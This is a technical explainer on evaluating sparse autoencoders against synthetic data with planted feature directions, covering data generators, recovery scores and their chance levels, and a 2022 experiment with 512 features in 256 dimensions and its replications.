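# Testing sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with planted features

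## Planted features and what it means to recover them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds its input using only a few of its hidden units at a time. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, train SAEs on a network's activations, the vectors it computes at some layer. They use SAEs because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A popular hypothesis is that activations are sums of simpler parts called features, each with its own fixed direction, and that only a few are present at a time. If so, an SAE might learn one hidden unit, or latent, for each feature.

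Nobody can directly check whether an SAE has found a language model's features, because nobody has a list of them. Researchers therefore create artificial activations from a set of directions they choose. They mix a few directions into each vector, train an SAE on the vectors, and compare the directions it learned with the ones they planted. From here on, "feature" means a direction that the experimenter planted. The full set of features is the true dictionary, and the directions that the SAE's latents write into its output make up the learned dictionary.

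### Good reconstruction from wrong directions

Reconstruction error alone doesn't show whether an SAE has recovered the planted features. It is usually measured by explained variance, the share of the data's variance that the SAE's output reproduces. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 equally frequent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per sample, and gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. BatchTopK, a common type of SAE, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent pointing even roughly in their direction (a cosine above 0.8). TopK, another type, recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data.

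The reconstruction from wrong directions there is imperfect, since it misses a third of the variance. But people training SAEs on language models would normally consider 0.67 fairly good, and they would have nothing else to compare it with. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single, easily measured number to guide their work and found nothing satisfactory. Toy models with known features, they write, were "crucial to our early progress".

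In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe their test as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails on data where features are directions by construction is unlikely to work on a language model, where that is only a hypothesis. Success on such a test shows much less, since the synthetic data may be easy in ways that real activations are not.

### The generator

Nearly all these experiments build their samples with some version of one formula:

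x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c_N f_N + b + noise

Here x is an artificial activation vector with n dimensions, and f₁ to f_N are the planted features, usually of length one. The coefficient cᵢ is how strongly feature i is present in the sample, and most coefficients are zero in any one sample. Many experiments leave out the constant offset b and the noise. When N is larger than n, the features cannot all be at right angles to one another, a condition known as superposition.

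The settings matter more than the formula. One setting is the number of active features, k. An experimenter can fix k or activate each feature independently, which makes k vary between samples. Korznikov and colleagues used the second method with a probability of 0.00625 per feature, which gives 20 active features on average with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A TopK SAE that always uses exactly 20 latents therefore has the wrong count on most samples, but it still did best.

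Studies also differ in the distribution of the nonzero coefficients. Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a log-normal distribution, whose values are always positive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a bell curve with the negative part cut off. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) drew them uniformly between 0 and 1, a choice they call arbitrary.

Features can all be equally frequent, or a few can be common and most rare, as seems likely in language. The last major setting is which features occur together. Having each feature occur independently is the simplest choice and probably the least realistic. Elhage and colleagues use one random draw for a whole group of features, so that fur, ears and eyes appear together or not at all. For mutually exclusive features, they let at most one in the set be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a more flexible method.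 They draw one normally distributed number per feature, with correlations between the numbers, and switch a feature on when its number passes a threshold. The threshold determines how often the feature occurs, and the correlations determine which features it tends to occur with.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. A sample with coefficients (2, 1, 0) lands at the point (1.5, 0.87). Because the three features add up to zero, coefficients (3, 2, 1) give exactly the same point, and no method can tell from the point alone which of the two the experimenter used. Assuming that few features are active rules out (3, 2, 1) but not (1, 0, −1), which also gives (1.5, 0.87) with two active features, and whose coefficients have a smaller total size.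 Singling out (2, 1, 0) therefore also requires assuming that coefficients are never negative.

Now suppose the directions are unknown too, and each feature is active one time in ten, independently of the others. About 73% of samples are then zero, 24% contain a single feature, and just under 3% contain two or three. A plot of the samples has a thin scatter of points and three dense rays coming out of the origin, one along each feature's direction, so the rays show the true dictionary.

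Reconstruction error does not favor those rays. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, with at most two active at a time. Their explained variance is 1, yet none of them points along f₂ or f₃. They are worse only in sparsity, because a sample containing f₂ alone needs two of these latents, while the true dictionary needs one. Finding the right directions therefore depends entirely on how the SAE enforces sparsity.

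### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has one hidden layer. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, lightly adapted:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc is the direction that one latent detects, b_enc shifts its sensitivity, and the function σ turns most latents off. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the columns of W_dec, each weighted by its latent's activation, to give the reconstruction x̂. These columns are the learned dictionary. Training minimises

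‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z) + αL_aux

where S is a sparsity penalty and L_aux an optional extra term that keeps latents from going permanently silent.

The oldest common version uses ReLU for σ, which sets negative values to zero, and the L1 penalty for S, which is the sum of the latents' absolute activations. TopK keeps the k largest activations in each sample and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does the same over a whole batch, keeping k per sample on average, so a complicated sample can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes anything below it. TopK and BatchTopK need no penalty because k sets the number of active latents, while the other two require tuning λ.

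The L1 penalty makes activations slightly too small, even when the learned dictionary is perfect. If a sample contains a single feature with coefficient c, and a latent with activation z has a decoder column of length one pointing exactly along that feature, the loss is (c − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = c − λ/2. Fixing the length of the decoder columns prevents the SAE from making the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking its activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

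Even a perfect dictionary does not guarantee correct activations. Suppose that, in the three-arrow example, each latent's encoder direction equals its feature and the biases are zero. The encoder handles a sample containing only f₁ correctly, because the other two latents receive negative inputs, which ReLU sets to zero. But a sample with coefficients (2, 1, 0) produces activations (1.5, 0, 0), which miss f₂. Better weights would help only partly. If x₁ and x₂ are the sample's two coordinates, the correct activation of the first latent is the larger of 0 and x₁ + |x₂|/√3, and a single linear map followed by a single ReLU cannot compute that absolute value.

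Bricken and colleagues knew that the SAE was a weak method. Finding the exact sparse code for a sample is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even when the dictionary is known, and decades of research have produced better approximations than the SAE encoder's single matrix and ReLU. They chose the SAE because it scales to very large datasets and because a stronger method might find features that the language model itself cannot use.

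### Where the method comes from

Planting a dictionary and trying to recover it predates SAEs and comes from dictionary learning, the part of signal processing that looks for directions in which a class of signals is sparse. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, studied when minimising an L1 objective recovers a dictionary from data made with it. They drew the coefficients from what they call the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, in which each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise drawn from a standard normal distribution. They also considered the Laplace distribution, which pairs naturally with an L1 objective, but rejected it because it never produces an exact zero.

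They proved that if the directions do not overlap too much, the true dictionary is very probably a local minimum of the cost once the number of samples exceeds a constant times N log N, which is far fewer samples than earlier arguments required. However, the theorem covers only dictionaries with as many features as dimensions, so it does not apply to superposition. Training also stays at a local minimum only if it gets close to it, and the theorem does not show that training will get close from other starting points. They checked the two-dimensional case numerically and found no false minima for typical data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) has a uniqueness theorem for nearly orthogonal features, under further conditions on the coefficients.

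Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their generator as an extension of the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, which they call the standard synthetic setting in SAE research. The main change to that model is that SAE researchers mostly plant positive coefficients, to suit latents that cannot go negative. Researchers had also tested autoencoders with an L1 penalty on planted features before the current wave of SAE research. In *Natural Representation of Composite Data with Replicated Autoencoders*, Negri, Bergamini and colleagues (2019) combined binary patterns by overlaying them, so that an entry was 1 if any active pattern had a 1 there. An ordinary autoencoder found all the patterns when there were 80, but when there were 160, only an autoencoder trained as several coupled copies found them all.

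The other root is *Toy Models of Superposition*, which studied how networks store features and only incidentally how to recover them. Elhage and colleagues mapped a vector of sparse coefficients c to a layer with fewer dimensions, h = Wc, and trained the network to reconstruct c as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. When features were common, the network kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more of them than it had dimensions, first in opposite pairs and then in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The three arrows above form one of these shapes, an equilateral triangle, which is the best arrangement for three equally important, equally rare features in two dimensions.

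### Random placement and learned placement

An experimenter can choose feature directions at random or let a small network learn them, and the resulting data differ. Random directions don't depend on which features occur together. In n dimensions, the cosines between them center on zero with a typical size of 1/√n, which is about 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.06 for 256.

Where a trained network places features depends on how often they are active and which ones are active together. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks put correlated features at right angles when there was room and close together when there was not. Features that were never active together tended to point in opposite directions. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions to store six features, grouped in three pairs whose members were always active together. When the features were very rarely active, they formed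 a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. When they were active more often, each pair collapsed into a single direction, roughly the average of the two.

Random placement is easier to score because every feature is in the data at full strength, so any feature the SAE misses counts against it. When a network learns the placement, it may have dropped a feature or merged it with its partner before the SAE received the data, and then no method could find it. Learned placement may be more realistic, but Elhage and colleagues count the geometry among the findings least certain to carry over to real networks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start from random directions and can then use gradient descent to reduce the overlaps, regardless of which features co-occur.

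### What no method can recover

No method can recover every property of the planted features, because different sets of features can produce the same data. Reordering the features along with their coefficients leaves the data unchanged, as does doubling a feature's length and halving its coefficient, or flipping the sign of both. Gribonval and Schnass fix the length of every direction at one and require recovery only up to order and sign. Requiring positive coefficients also removes the sign ambiguity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also allows for SAEs with more latents than there are planted features, and defines full recovery as recovery up to reordering and any number of extra latents that stay at zero. Recovery scores therefore compare directions by the angle between them and ignore numbering.

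A more serious loss comes from features that always occur together in fixed proportion. Suppose that feature B is present exactly when feature A is, with r times its coefficient. Their joint contribution to every sample is

c_A f_A + r c_A f_B = c_A(f_A + r f_B)

and only the sum f_A + r f_B ever appears in the data. Any other two directions with the same sum would have produced identical samples. Sparsity does not break the tie in favour of the truth, either. If the two features are at right angles and r is 1, two separate latents cost 2c_A under the L1 penalty, while one latent along the sum costs about 1.41c_A and uses one active latent instead of two. The merged answer is the better one by every standard the SAE has, and it is hard to call it wrong: for an observer of the activations, A and B simply are one feature. An experimenter who scores the merger as a failure is asking for something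 that the data do not contain. In the same way a feature that is always on at constant strength disappears into the offset b.

However, when two features always occur together but their strengths vary separately, as in the pairs of Elhage and colleagues, the samples fill the wedge between the two feature directions. The edges of the wedge are the features, so the data contain the information needed to identify them. Experiments are needed to determine whether an SAE uses that information.

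### A rough gauge of difficulty

Between the easy cases and the impossible ones it helps to have some measure of how crowded the data are. One comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from a small number of linear measurements. Elhage and colleagues cite the standard result that, in various settings, one can recover a vector of N entries with k nonzero from n measurements only if n is at least of the order of k log(N/k). Dividing by n gives a ratio,

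k ln(N/k) / n

and the lower it is, the more room there is. For 5 active features out of 512 in 256 dimensions, N/k is 102.4, its natural logarithm is 4.63, and the ratio is 5 × 4.63 / 256, or about 0.09. For the data of Korznikov and colleagues, with 20 active out of 3,200 in 100 dimensions, it is about 1.01, eleven times as high.

"Of the order of" leaves out an unknown constant, so neither number shows a pass or a fail, and the ratio is useful only for comparing datasets. It also requires k to be much smaller than N. For the three arrows, the ratio falls from 0.55 with one active feature to 0.41 with two, although two are plainly harder to recover. The underlying result assumes that the dictionary is already known and that any algorithm can be used to find the coefficients of one sample. An SAE's encoder is much weaker than the best such algorithm, so its coefficients can be wrong even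 when the ratio is low.

The dictionary, however, is the same in every sample, and training can use millions of samples. At a ratio of 1.01, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 features from the same data. Crowding cannot explain this gap. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to TopK's hard limit on the number of active features in each sample, which gives training less freedom to settle on a different set of directions.

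## How recovery is scored

The finding that BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200 features depends on the threshold that Korznikov and colleagues chose, a cosine of 0.8. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. Most recovery scores start from a table of cosines between every feature and every latent's decoder direction. They reduce the table to a single number in different ways, and the choice of method can change which of two SAEs looks better.

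### A small dictionary to score

Take three features, f₁, f₂ and f₃, each of length one and all at right angles to one another. Suppose an SAE has learned the latents d₁ = f₁, d₂ = f₁ and d₃ = (f₂ + f₃)/√2. It has found f₁ twice and merged the other two features into a composed latent, meaning a latent that points along a sum of features. The cosines are:

| | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
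| f₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.707 |
| f₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.707 |

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) takes the highest value in each row and averages over the features. With N features and M latents, it is

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

In this example, MMCS is (1 + 0.707 + 0.707)/3, or 0.805. Two features can match the same latent, as f₂ and f₃ do. MMCS doesn't penalize latents that match no feature, so adding a latent never lowers the score, and larger dictionaries have an advantage even if the extra latents are useless.

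The reverse mean takes the highest value in each column and averages over the latents:

reverse mean = (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

This gives (1 + 1 + 0.707)/3, or 0.902. It is higher because f₁, the one feature the SAE got right, now counts twice. The reverse mean leaves out any feature that no latent resembles, so three latents that all matched f₁ would score a perfect 1.

A third option is the share of features whose best cosine exceeds a threshold, usually 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95. Only f₁ passes at any of these, so the share is 1/3. This is probably the easiest score to interpret, but it depends on the threshold when latents are slightly impure. A latent that mixes two features at right angles in the ratio 2:1 has a cosine of 0.894 with the stronger one, which passes at 0.8 but not at 0.9. At 3:1 the cosine is 0.949, which passes at 0.9 but falls just short of 0.95.

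### One latent per feature

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each latent to match only one feature. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take it from independent component analysis, a set of methods for separating mixed signals, and define it as

MCC = (1/min(N, M)) max Σ |cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)|

where the sum runs over pairs in a one-to-one matching, and the maximum is over all such matchings. In the example, f₁ goes with d₁ and scores 1. One of the merged features, say f₂, goes with d₃ and scores 0.707. That leaves f₃ with the spare copy of f₁, which scores 0. The MCC is 1.707/3, or 0.569.

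Researchers usually find the best matching with the Hungarian algorithm, which avoids trying every combination. Repeatedly taking the highest remaining cosine can produce a much worse matching. For example, say one feature has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two latents, and another has 0.85 and 0.1 with the same two. Taking the 0.9 first leaves the second feature with 0.1, for a mean of 0.5, while the best matching has a mean of 0.825.

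The formula divides by the smaller of N and M, so a narrow SAE is not penalized for features it has no room for. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built an ideal SAE whose latents were exactly the first 4,096 of 16,384 features, and its MCC was 1 by construction. The formula also takes an absolute value, so a latent pointing in exactly the opposite direction to a feature still scores 1. This suits the data of Song and colleagues, whose coefficients can be negative, but it overstates recovery when coefficients are always positive, because a latent with nonnegative activations can then only subtract the feature.

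MCC can also refer to a slightly different score. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the Pearson correlation instead of the cosine. They apply it to the dictionary, and separately to the codes, where it measures how closely a latent's activation follows a feature's coefficient from sample to sample. This is a natural choice for codes but a little odd for directions, because the Pearson correlation first subtracts each vector's average entry, which makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0 but a correlation of −0.5. In 8 dimensions, which most of their synthetic experiments use, the same pair has a correlation of −0.14, and the difference shrinks toward zero as dimensions are added.

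Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report MCC together with uniqueness, which is meant to reveal duplicates. They find the closest feature to each latent, count the distinct features, and divide by the number of latents. In the example, f₁ is the closest feature to both d₁ and d₂, while d₃ is equally close to f₂ and f₃ but is matched to only one of them, so uniqueness is 2/3. The score doesn't depend on how close each match is.

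### Latents as detectors

All the scores so far, apart from the correlation of codes, use only the decoder. A latent is also supposed to detect its feature, and this depends on the encoder and the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to its closest feature, again by absolute cosine, and then compare when the two are active:

precision = samples where both are active / samples where the latent is active

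recall = samples where both are active / samples where the feature is active

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each score is averaged over the latents. Accuracy would be misleading because features are rare. A latent that never activates is 99% accurate for a feature present in 1% of samples, but its recall is 0.

To score the example, suppose each feature is present in one sample in ten, independently of the others, and each latent activates whenever a feature it points along is present. Then d₁ and d₂ detect f₁ perfectly. If d₃ is matched to f₂, its recall is 1, but it also activates for f₃, so its precision is 0.1/0.19, or 0.526, and its F1 is 0.690. The mean F1 over the three latents is 0.897.

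The table below gives every score for this SAE, and again after deleting the redundant latent d₂.

| Score | All three latents | Without d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| MMCS | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Reverse mean | 0.902 | 0.854 |
| Share of features above 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| MCC | 0.569 | 0.854 |
| Uniqueness | 0.667 | 1 |
| Mean F1 | 0.897 | 0.845 |

Deleting d₂ doesn't change which features the SAE has found, yet MCC rises by half and F1 falls. The scores change differently because they average over different things. MMCS and the threshold share give each feature equal weight, so a duplicate has no effect. The reverse mean and F1 give each latent equal weight, so a second copy of a good latent raises them. MCC averages over pairs, and deleting d₂ removes the pair that scored 0. If a paper reports only one of these scores, the same SAE can look good or poor depending on which one it is, and comparisons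 between SAEs of different widths are especially unreliable.

F1 also depends on which features occur together. If f₂ and f₃ always appear together, d₃ never activates for one without the other, and its F1 rises from 0.690 to 1 while every cosine stays the same. If their coefficients are also always equal, only the sum of f₂ and f₃ can be recovered from the data, as explained above. The best dictionary learnable from such data has an MMCS of 0.805, so a score below 1 doesn't always mean that the SAE failed.

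The best setting for an SAE can also depend on whether detection or direction is being scored. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that allowing more active latents per sample raises recall and lowers precision. Chanin found that MCC stays high as the number of active latents grows, whereas F1 peaks and then falls for most architectures. One reason is that F1 counts any activation above zero as active, so a latent with the right direction loses precision when it activates weakly on samples without its feature.

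### Chance levels

Even random latents have an MMCS above zero, because each feature gets the best of many tries. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact density of the cosine ρ between two random directions in n dimensions:

g(ρ) = Γ(n/2) / (√π Γ((n−1)/2)) × (1 − ρ²)^((n−3)/2)

When n is large, this is close to a bell curve whose standard deviation is the 1/√n mentioned earlier. The largest of M independent draws from a standard bell curve is roughly √(2 ln M), so

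best cosine among M random latents ≈ √(2 ln M / n)

This approximation gives about 0.22 for 512 latents in 256 dimensions and about 0.40 for 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions. Both figures are somewhat too high, since the exact density gives averages of about 0.19 and 0.35. An MMCS of 0.35 on data like those of Korznikov and colleagues is therefore consistent with an autoencoder that has learned nothing. It is also consistent with one whose latents each mix many features, since a latent that sums eight orthogonal features in equal amounts has a cosine of 0.35 with each of them.

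Chance matches are much less likely at high thresholds. The main theorems of Cai and colleagues concern the closest pair in a whole set of random directions, which is typically closer than one feature's best match. For 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, their limiting formula puts the cosine of that pair at about 0.53. So although BatchTopK recovered only three features at a threshold of 0.8, those matches were not due to chance.

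When features are crowded, the 0.8 threshold can also count one latent as recovering two features. A random feature among 3,200 in 100 dimensions typically has a neighbor with a cosine of about 0.35. A latent that merges the two equally has a cosine of √((1 + 0.35)/2), or about 0.82, with each, so the threshold share would include both features at 0.8 and neither at 0.9.

In very small experiments, the chance level can be high. Song and colleagues planted 16 features in 8 dimensions and trained SAEs with 16 latents. The square-root formula is unreliable with so few dimensions, but a rough calculation from the exact density puts the MCC of 16 random latents at about 0.6. Their TopK SAE clearly succeeded, with an MCC of 0.97, but their standard SAE reached only 0.63, which is hardly better than chance. The same caution applies to their pairwise MCC, which compares two learned dictionaries.

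Uniqueness also has a chance level. When there are as many latents as features, and each latent's closest feature is effectively random, about 63% of the features are the closest match for at least one latent, so the 2/3 in the worked example is close to chance.

### Why averages need a histogram

Suppose that two SAEs each have an MMCS of 0.68 on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The first has found half the features exactly and has no latents for the other half, which score 0.35 by chance. The second has a latent with a cosine of about 0.68 for every feature, roughly what merging features in pairs would give. The first is much more useful for interpreting a network because its good latents can be used as they are, while the second has no latent that stands for a single feature.

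A histogram of each feature's best cosine distinguishes the two cases. The half-successful SAE produces one peak near 1 and another at the chance level, while the blurred SAE produces a single peak in the middle. The histogram also makes the choice of threshold less important, because readers can see how many features lie just above or below it.

The shape of the histogram does not show which features are missing, so Korznikov and colleagues plot recovery against how often each feature occurs. If the missing features are mostly rare, more training data might help. It would be less likely to fix an SAE that merges features at every frequency.

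### Right direction, wrong effect

Researchers often want to use latents to change what a network does, for instance by switching one off to remove a concept. In synthetic data, removing feature i from a sample means subtracting cᵢfᵢ. Switching off latent j subtracts zⱼdⱼ from the reconstruction, where zⱼ is the latent's activation. The two are equal only if both the activation and the direction are right, and cosine similarity measures only the direction.

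In the worked example, if d₁ and d₂ each carry half of f₁, switching off d₁ removes only half the feature. If d₂ never activates, switching it off does nothing, even though its cosine with f₁ is 1. On a sample that contains only f₂, with a coefficient of 1, d₃ contributes 0.5f₂ + 0.5f₃, so switching it off removes half of f₂ along with some f₃ that was not in the sample.

Chanin showed that a language model's SAE can score well on detection even when its latents have the wrong effects. He took a publicly available SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each latent still activated on the same inputs but wrote some other latent's direction. Scores based on detection barely changed. Accuracy at predicting properties of a text from five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857, and a score for how well short descriptions predict a latent's activity stayed at 0.790.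 But on a test of whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others, the SAE's score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, the same as that of an SAE with random weights.

The same shuffle would not change MMCS, MCC or the threshold share, because the set of decoder directions stays the same. Adding a correlation of codes, as O'Neill and colleagues do, would not reveal the fault if the codes and the directions each had their own best matching, because a shuffled version of a perfect SAE would still get perfect scores on both. The F1 of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would fall sharply, because they choose the feature by the latent's decoder direction and then test whether the encoder detects that same feature.

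Causal tests on language models do not show whether the directions are right, either. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs with some weights frozen at random values or kept close to their random starting values. These scored 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Planted features permit a stricter test because the experimenter knows cᵢfᵢ for every sample and can compare it with the matched latent's contribution to the reconstruction.

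## The 2022 experiment with 512 features in 256 dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* gave researchers reason to think that networks store more features than they have dimensions, but researchers still needed a way to extract those features. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture suspected that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty might reconstruct its inputs well and still learn the wrong directions. In December 2022 they published a test on planted features, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. To their "slight surprise", the autoencoder recovered nearly all the features. The same method did much worse when they tried it on a small language model, and much of the follow-up work in 2023 dealt with that difference.

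### The data

The team drew 512 directions uniformly at random from the unit sphere in 256 dimensions. Each sample contained 5 features on average, with coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With these numbers, the compressed-sensing ratio is about 0.09, as calculated earlier, so the data are not at all crowded.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso complain that toy experiments typically plant fewer than 10 features and give them unrealistic properties. With 512 features, this experiment escapes the complaint about size. The team also tried to make the features realistic, by making some more common than others and by making some tend to occur together. They chose the active features in four steps:

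1. Draw a vector of 512 numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and a random but fixed covariance matrix.
2. Replace each number with its position on the standard normal cumulative curve, which gives a value uᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. Shrink each uᵢ by a factor that decays exponentially with i, so that features early in the list are more common.
4. Rescale the 512 values so that their mean is 5/512, and use them as the probabilities of 512 separate coin flips.

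A reader of the post doubted that these steps make features occur together. The steps correlate the probabilities, but each coin flip is independent once the probabilities are set, so knowing that feature 1 is present gives no information about feature 2. The reply in the comments was that the reader was right.

How much this matters depends on whether the team drew the normal vector once for the whole dataset or again for every sample, and their description fits either reading. If they drew it once, the features have unequal frequencies but are otherwise independent. If they drew it for every sample, the features are correlated, but only weakly. In the extreme case, two features always have identical normal draws with variance 1, so they share the same u. The mean of u² is 1/3, while the mean product of two independent values is 1/4, so the two features occur together only a third more often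 than chance. For features of average frequency, seeing one raises the probability of the other from about 1% to 1.3%. With the threshold method that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, identical draws would make two equally common features always occur together.

So the experiment is a reasonable test of unequal frequencies, and hardly a test of correlation at all.

### What the autoencoder recovered

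The SAE had 512 latents, one for each feature, with ReLU activations and decoder columns of length one. The team trained many copies with different values of the L1 coefficient α, which sets the strength of the sparsity penalty, and scored each copy by MMCS.

The SAE recovered the planted features well for α between about 0.03 and 0.3. Above that range, too few latents activated. Below it, the SAE could reach a low reconstruction error while recovering the features poorly, much as BatchTopK later did in the test by Korznikov and colleagues.

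The values of α look arbitrary, but the loss function gives them a meaning. With n dimensions and M latents, the team minimised

‖x − x̂‖²/n + (α/M) Σⱼ |zⱼ|

Multiplying through by n turns this into the loss given earlier, with λ = αn/M. For 256 dimensions and 512 latents, λ is α/2, so the good range for λ is roughly 0.015 to 0.15. The penalty shrinks coefficients by λ/2, which is between 0.0075 and 0.075 over this range. Coefficients average 0.5, so at the strong end of the range an SAE with perfect directions, and therefore a perfect MMCS, would still underestimate a typical feature by about 15% and would miss a feature when its coefficient was below 0.075.

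The team next varied the number of latents. Dictionaries between one and eight times the true size recovered the features almost completely, though MMCS fell slowly as they grew. Chance cannot explain the high scores, because the best of 4,096 random latents in 256 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.25 with a given feature. This was encouraging for work on real networks, where nobody knows the right number of latents, because it suggested that researchers could err on the large side. However, a high MMCS for a dictionary eight times too large shows only that it contains the features. Researchers would still have to identify the spare latents, which could outnumber the features by up to seven to one.

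In an appendix, the team also tested a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove noise added to its input. It also recovered the features, but on simpler data in which all features were equally frequent and no attempt was made to correlate them. Its MMCS was usually very slightly lower, and the noise level needed more careful tuning than the L1 coefficient, so the team left noise out of the other experiments.

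### The penalty and the dictionary size

When the team varied the penalty α and the dictionary size together, larger dictionaries appeared to need larger penalties. On a heat map of MMCS, the edge of the region with high MMCS ran along a diagonal. The team concluded that anyone using the method would have to search over both settings at once.

A reader questioned the diagonal, arguing that adding useless latents shouldn't change how strong a penalty the useful ones can tolerate unless the code divided the loss by the number of latents. The code did divide the loss this way. In the formula above, doubling M halves λ, so a larger dictionary gets a weaker penalty at the same α. With eight times as many latents, λ is α/16 instead of α/2, and α has to run from about 0.24 to 2.4 to cover the same range of λ. The weaker penalty may also partly explain the slow fall in MMCS for larger dictionaries.

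At first the team defended the division as a practical way to stop the sparsity term from growing with the dictionary. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs (2023), in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* rebuilt the experiment from scratch because the original code was proprietary. They again measured MMCS with the true dictionary over a grid of penalties and sizes, repeated two of the diagnostics described below, and reported that the toy results replicated. The diagonal also reappeared. Two weeks later, Cunningham (2023), in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* reported that it followed a constant ratio between dictionary size and α. Once the replicators removed the division, a single L1 coefficient worked over a broad range of dictionary sizes.

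Sharkey later called the division "pretty silly". He wrote that if the number of features is fixed, the total penalty should not weaken as the dictionary grows. The advice to search over both settings at once was therefore based largely on an artefact of the division.

### Choosing the settings without the true dictionary

Because real networks have no known true dictionary, the team proposed three measurements to identify the same good settings (a dictionary of the true size and α between 0.03 and 0.3) without using the planted features.

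The first method was to count dead latents, which the team defined as latents that had not activated in the last 500 training batches, or 128,000 samples. On the planted data, dead latents almost never appeared when there were no more latents than features. They began to appear when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong, presumably because the extra latents were unnecessary. The largest dictionary without dead latents had exactly as many latents as there were features. The strongest penalty it could take without producing dead latents was an α of 0.177, well inside the good range.

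In the second method, which the team called loss stickiness, they looked for flat regions in the loss. As α increased, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant over a range and then jumped. The sparsity term also had a flat region before it fell to zero. Where the two flat regions overlapped, MMCS was high. To search over dictionary sizes as well, the team took the logarithm of each term, standardised both and added them. The resulting map still showed clearly where the penalty became too strong, but the right dictionary size was much harder to read from it.

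Slides from early 2023 marked this method as deprecated. The explanation in the comments on *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* was that the way of combining the two losses had been "pretty cursed". The method was dropped because the differences between full and partial recovery were hard to see and looking at the two losses separately seemed better, not for any theoretical reason.

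The third method compared learned dictionaries with each other. It rests on the idea that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so SAEs that agree are probably right. For each latent in a smaller dictionary, the team found the closest latent in a larger one and averaged the cosines. They reasoned through the possible cases:

- If both dictionaries have the true size, both learn the features and agree almost perfectly.
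- If the larger one is too large, it still contains the features, and its spare latents don't count, because each latent in the smaller dictionary looks only for its best match.
- If both are too large, the smaller one has spare latents of its own, which match nothing well and lower the average.
- If the smaller one is too small, it learns either combinations of features or only the most common features, and agreement falls.

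Agreement should then peak when the smaller dictionary has the true size, and the team said that their results confirmed this.

Robert Huben (2023), in *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, read the same heat map differently and thought the highest agreement was at half the true size, with α at 0.18. The last case in the list is the weak point, because a small SAE will disagree with a larger one if it learns combinations, but will agree with it very well if it learns only the most common features, which the larger one also contains. Huben suspected that small dictionaries were doing the second, picking up features in descending order of frequency. If he was right, high agreement shows that a dictionary is not too large, but it could still be too small.

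### A language model with 31 million parameters

The team then applied all three methods to a language model they had trained on Wikipedia text, a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters. They trained the SAEs on activations from its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position in the text separately. These activations have 1,024 dimensions, four times as many as the vectors that pass between the model's layers.

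All the diagnostics behaved differently than they had on planted data. Even the largest dictionary, with 102,400 latents, had no dead ones. Taken at face value, this meant the model was using more than 102,400 directions. The team divided that number by the 256 dimensions of the vectors passing between layers and got over 400 directions per dimension. Dividing by the MLP's 1,024 dimensions instead gives 100, which is still high. The team asked readers to take their estimate with "a very heavy pinch of salt".

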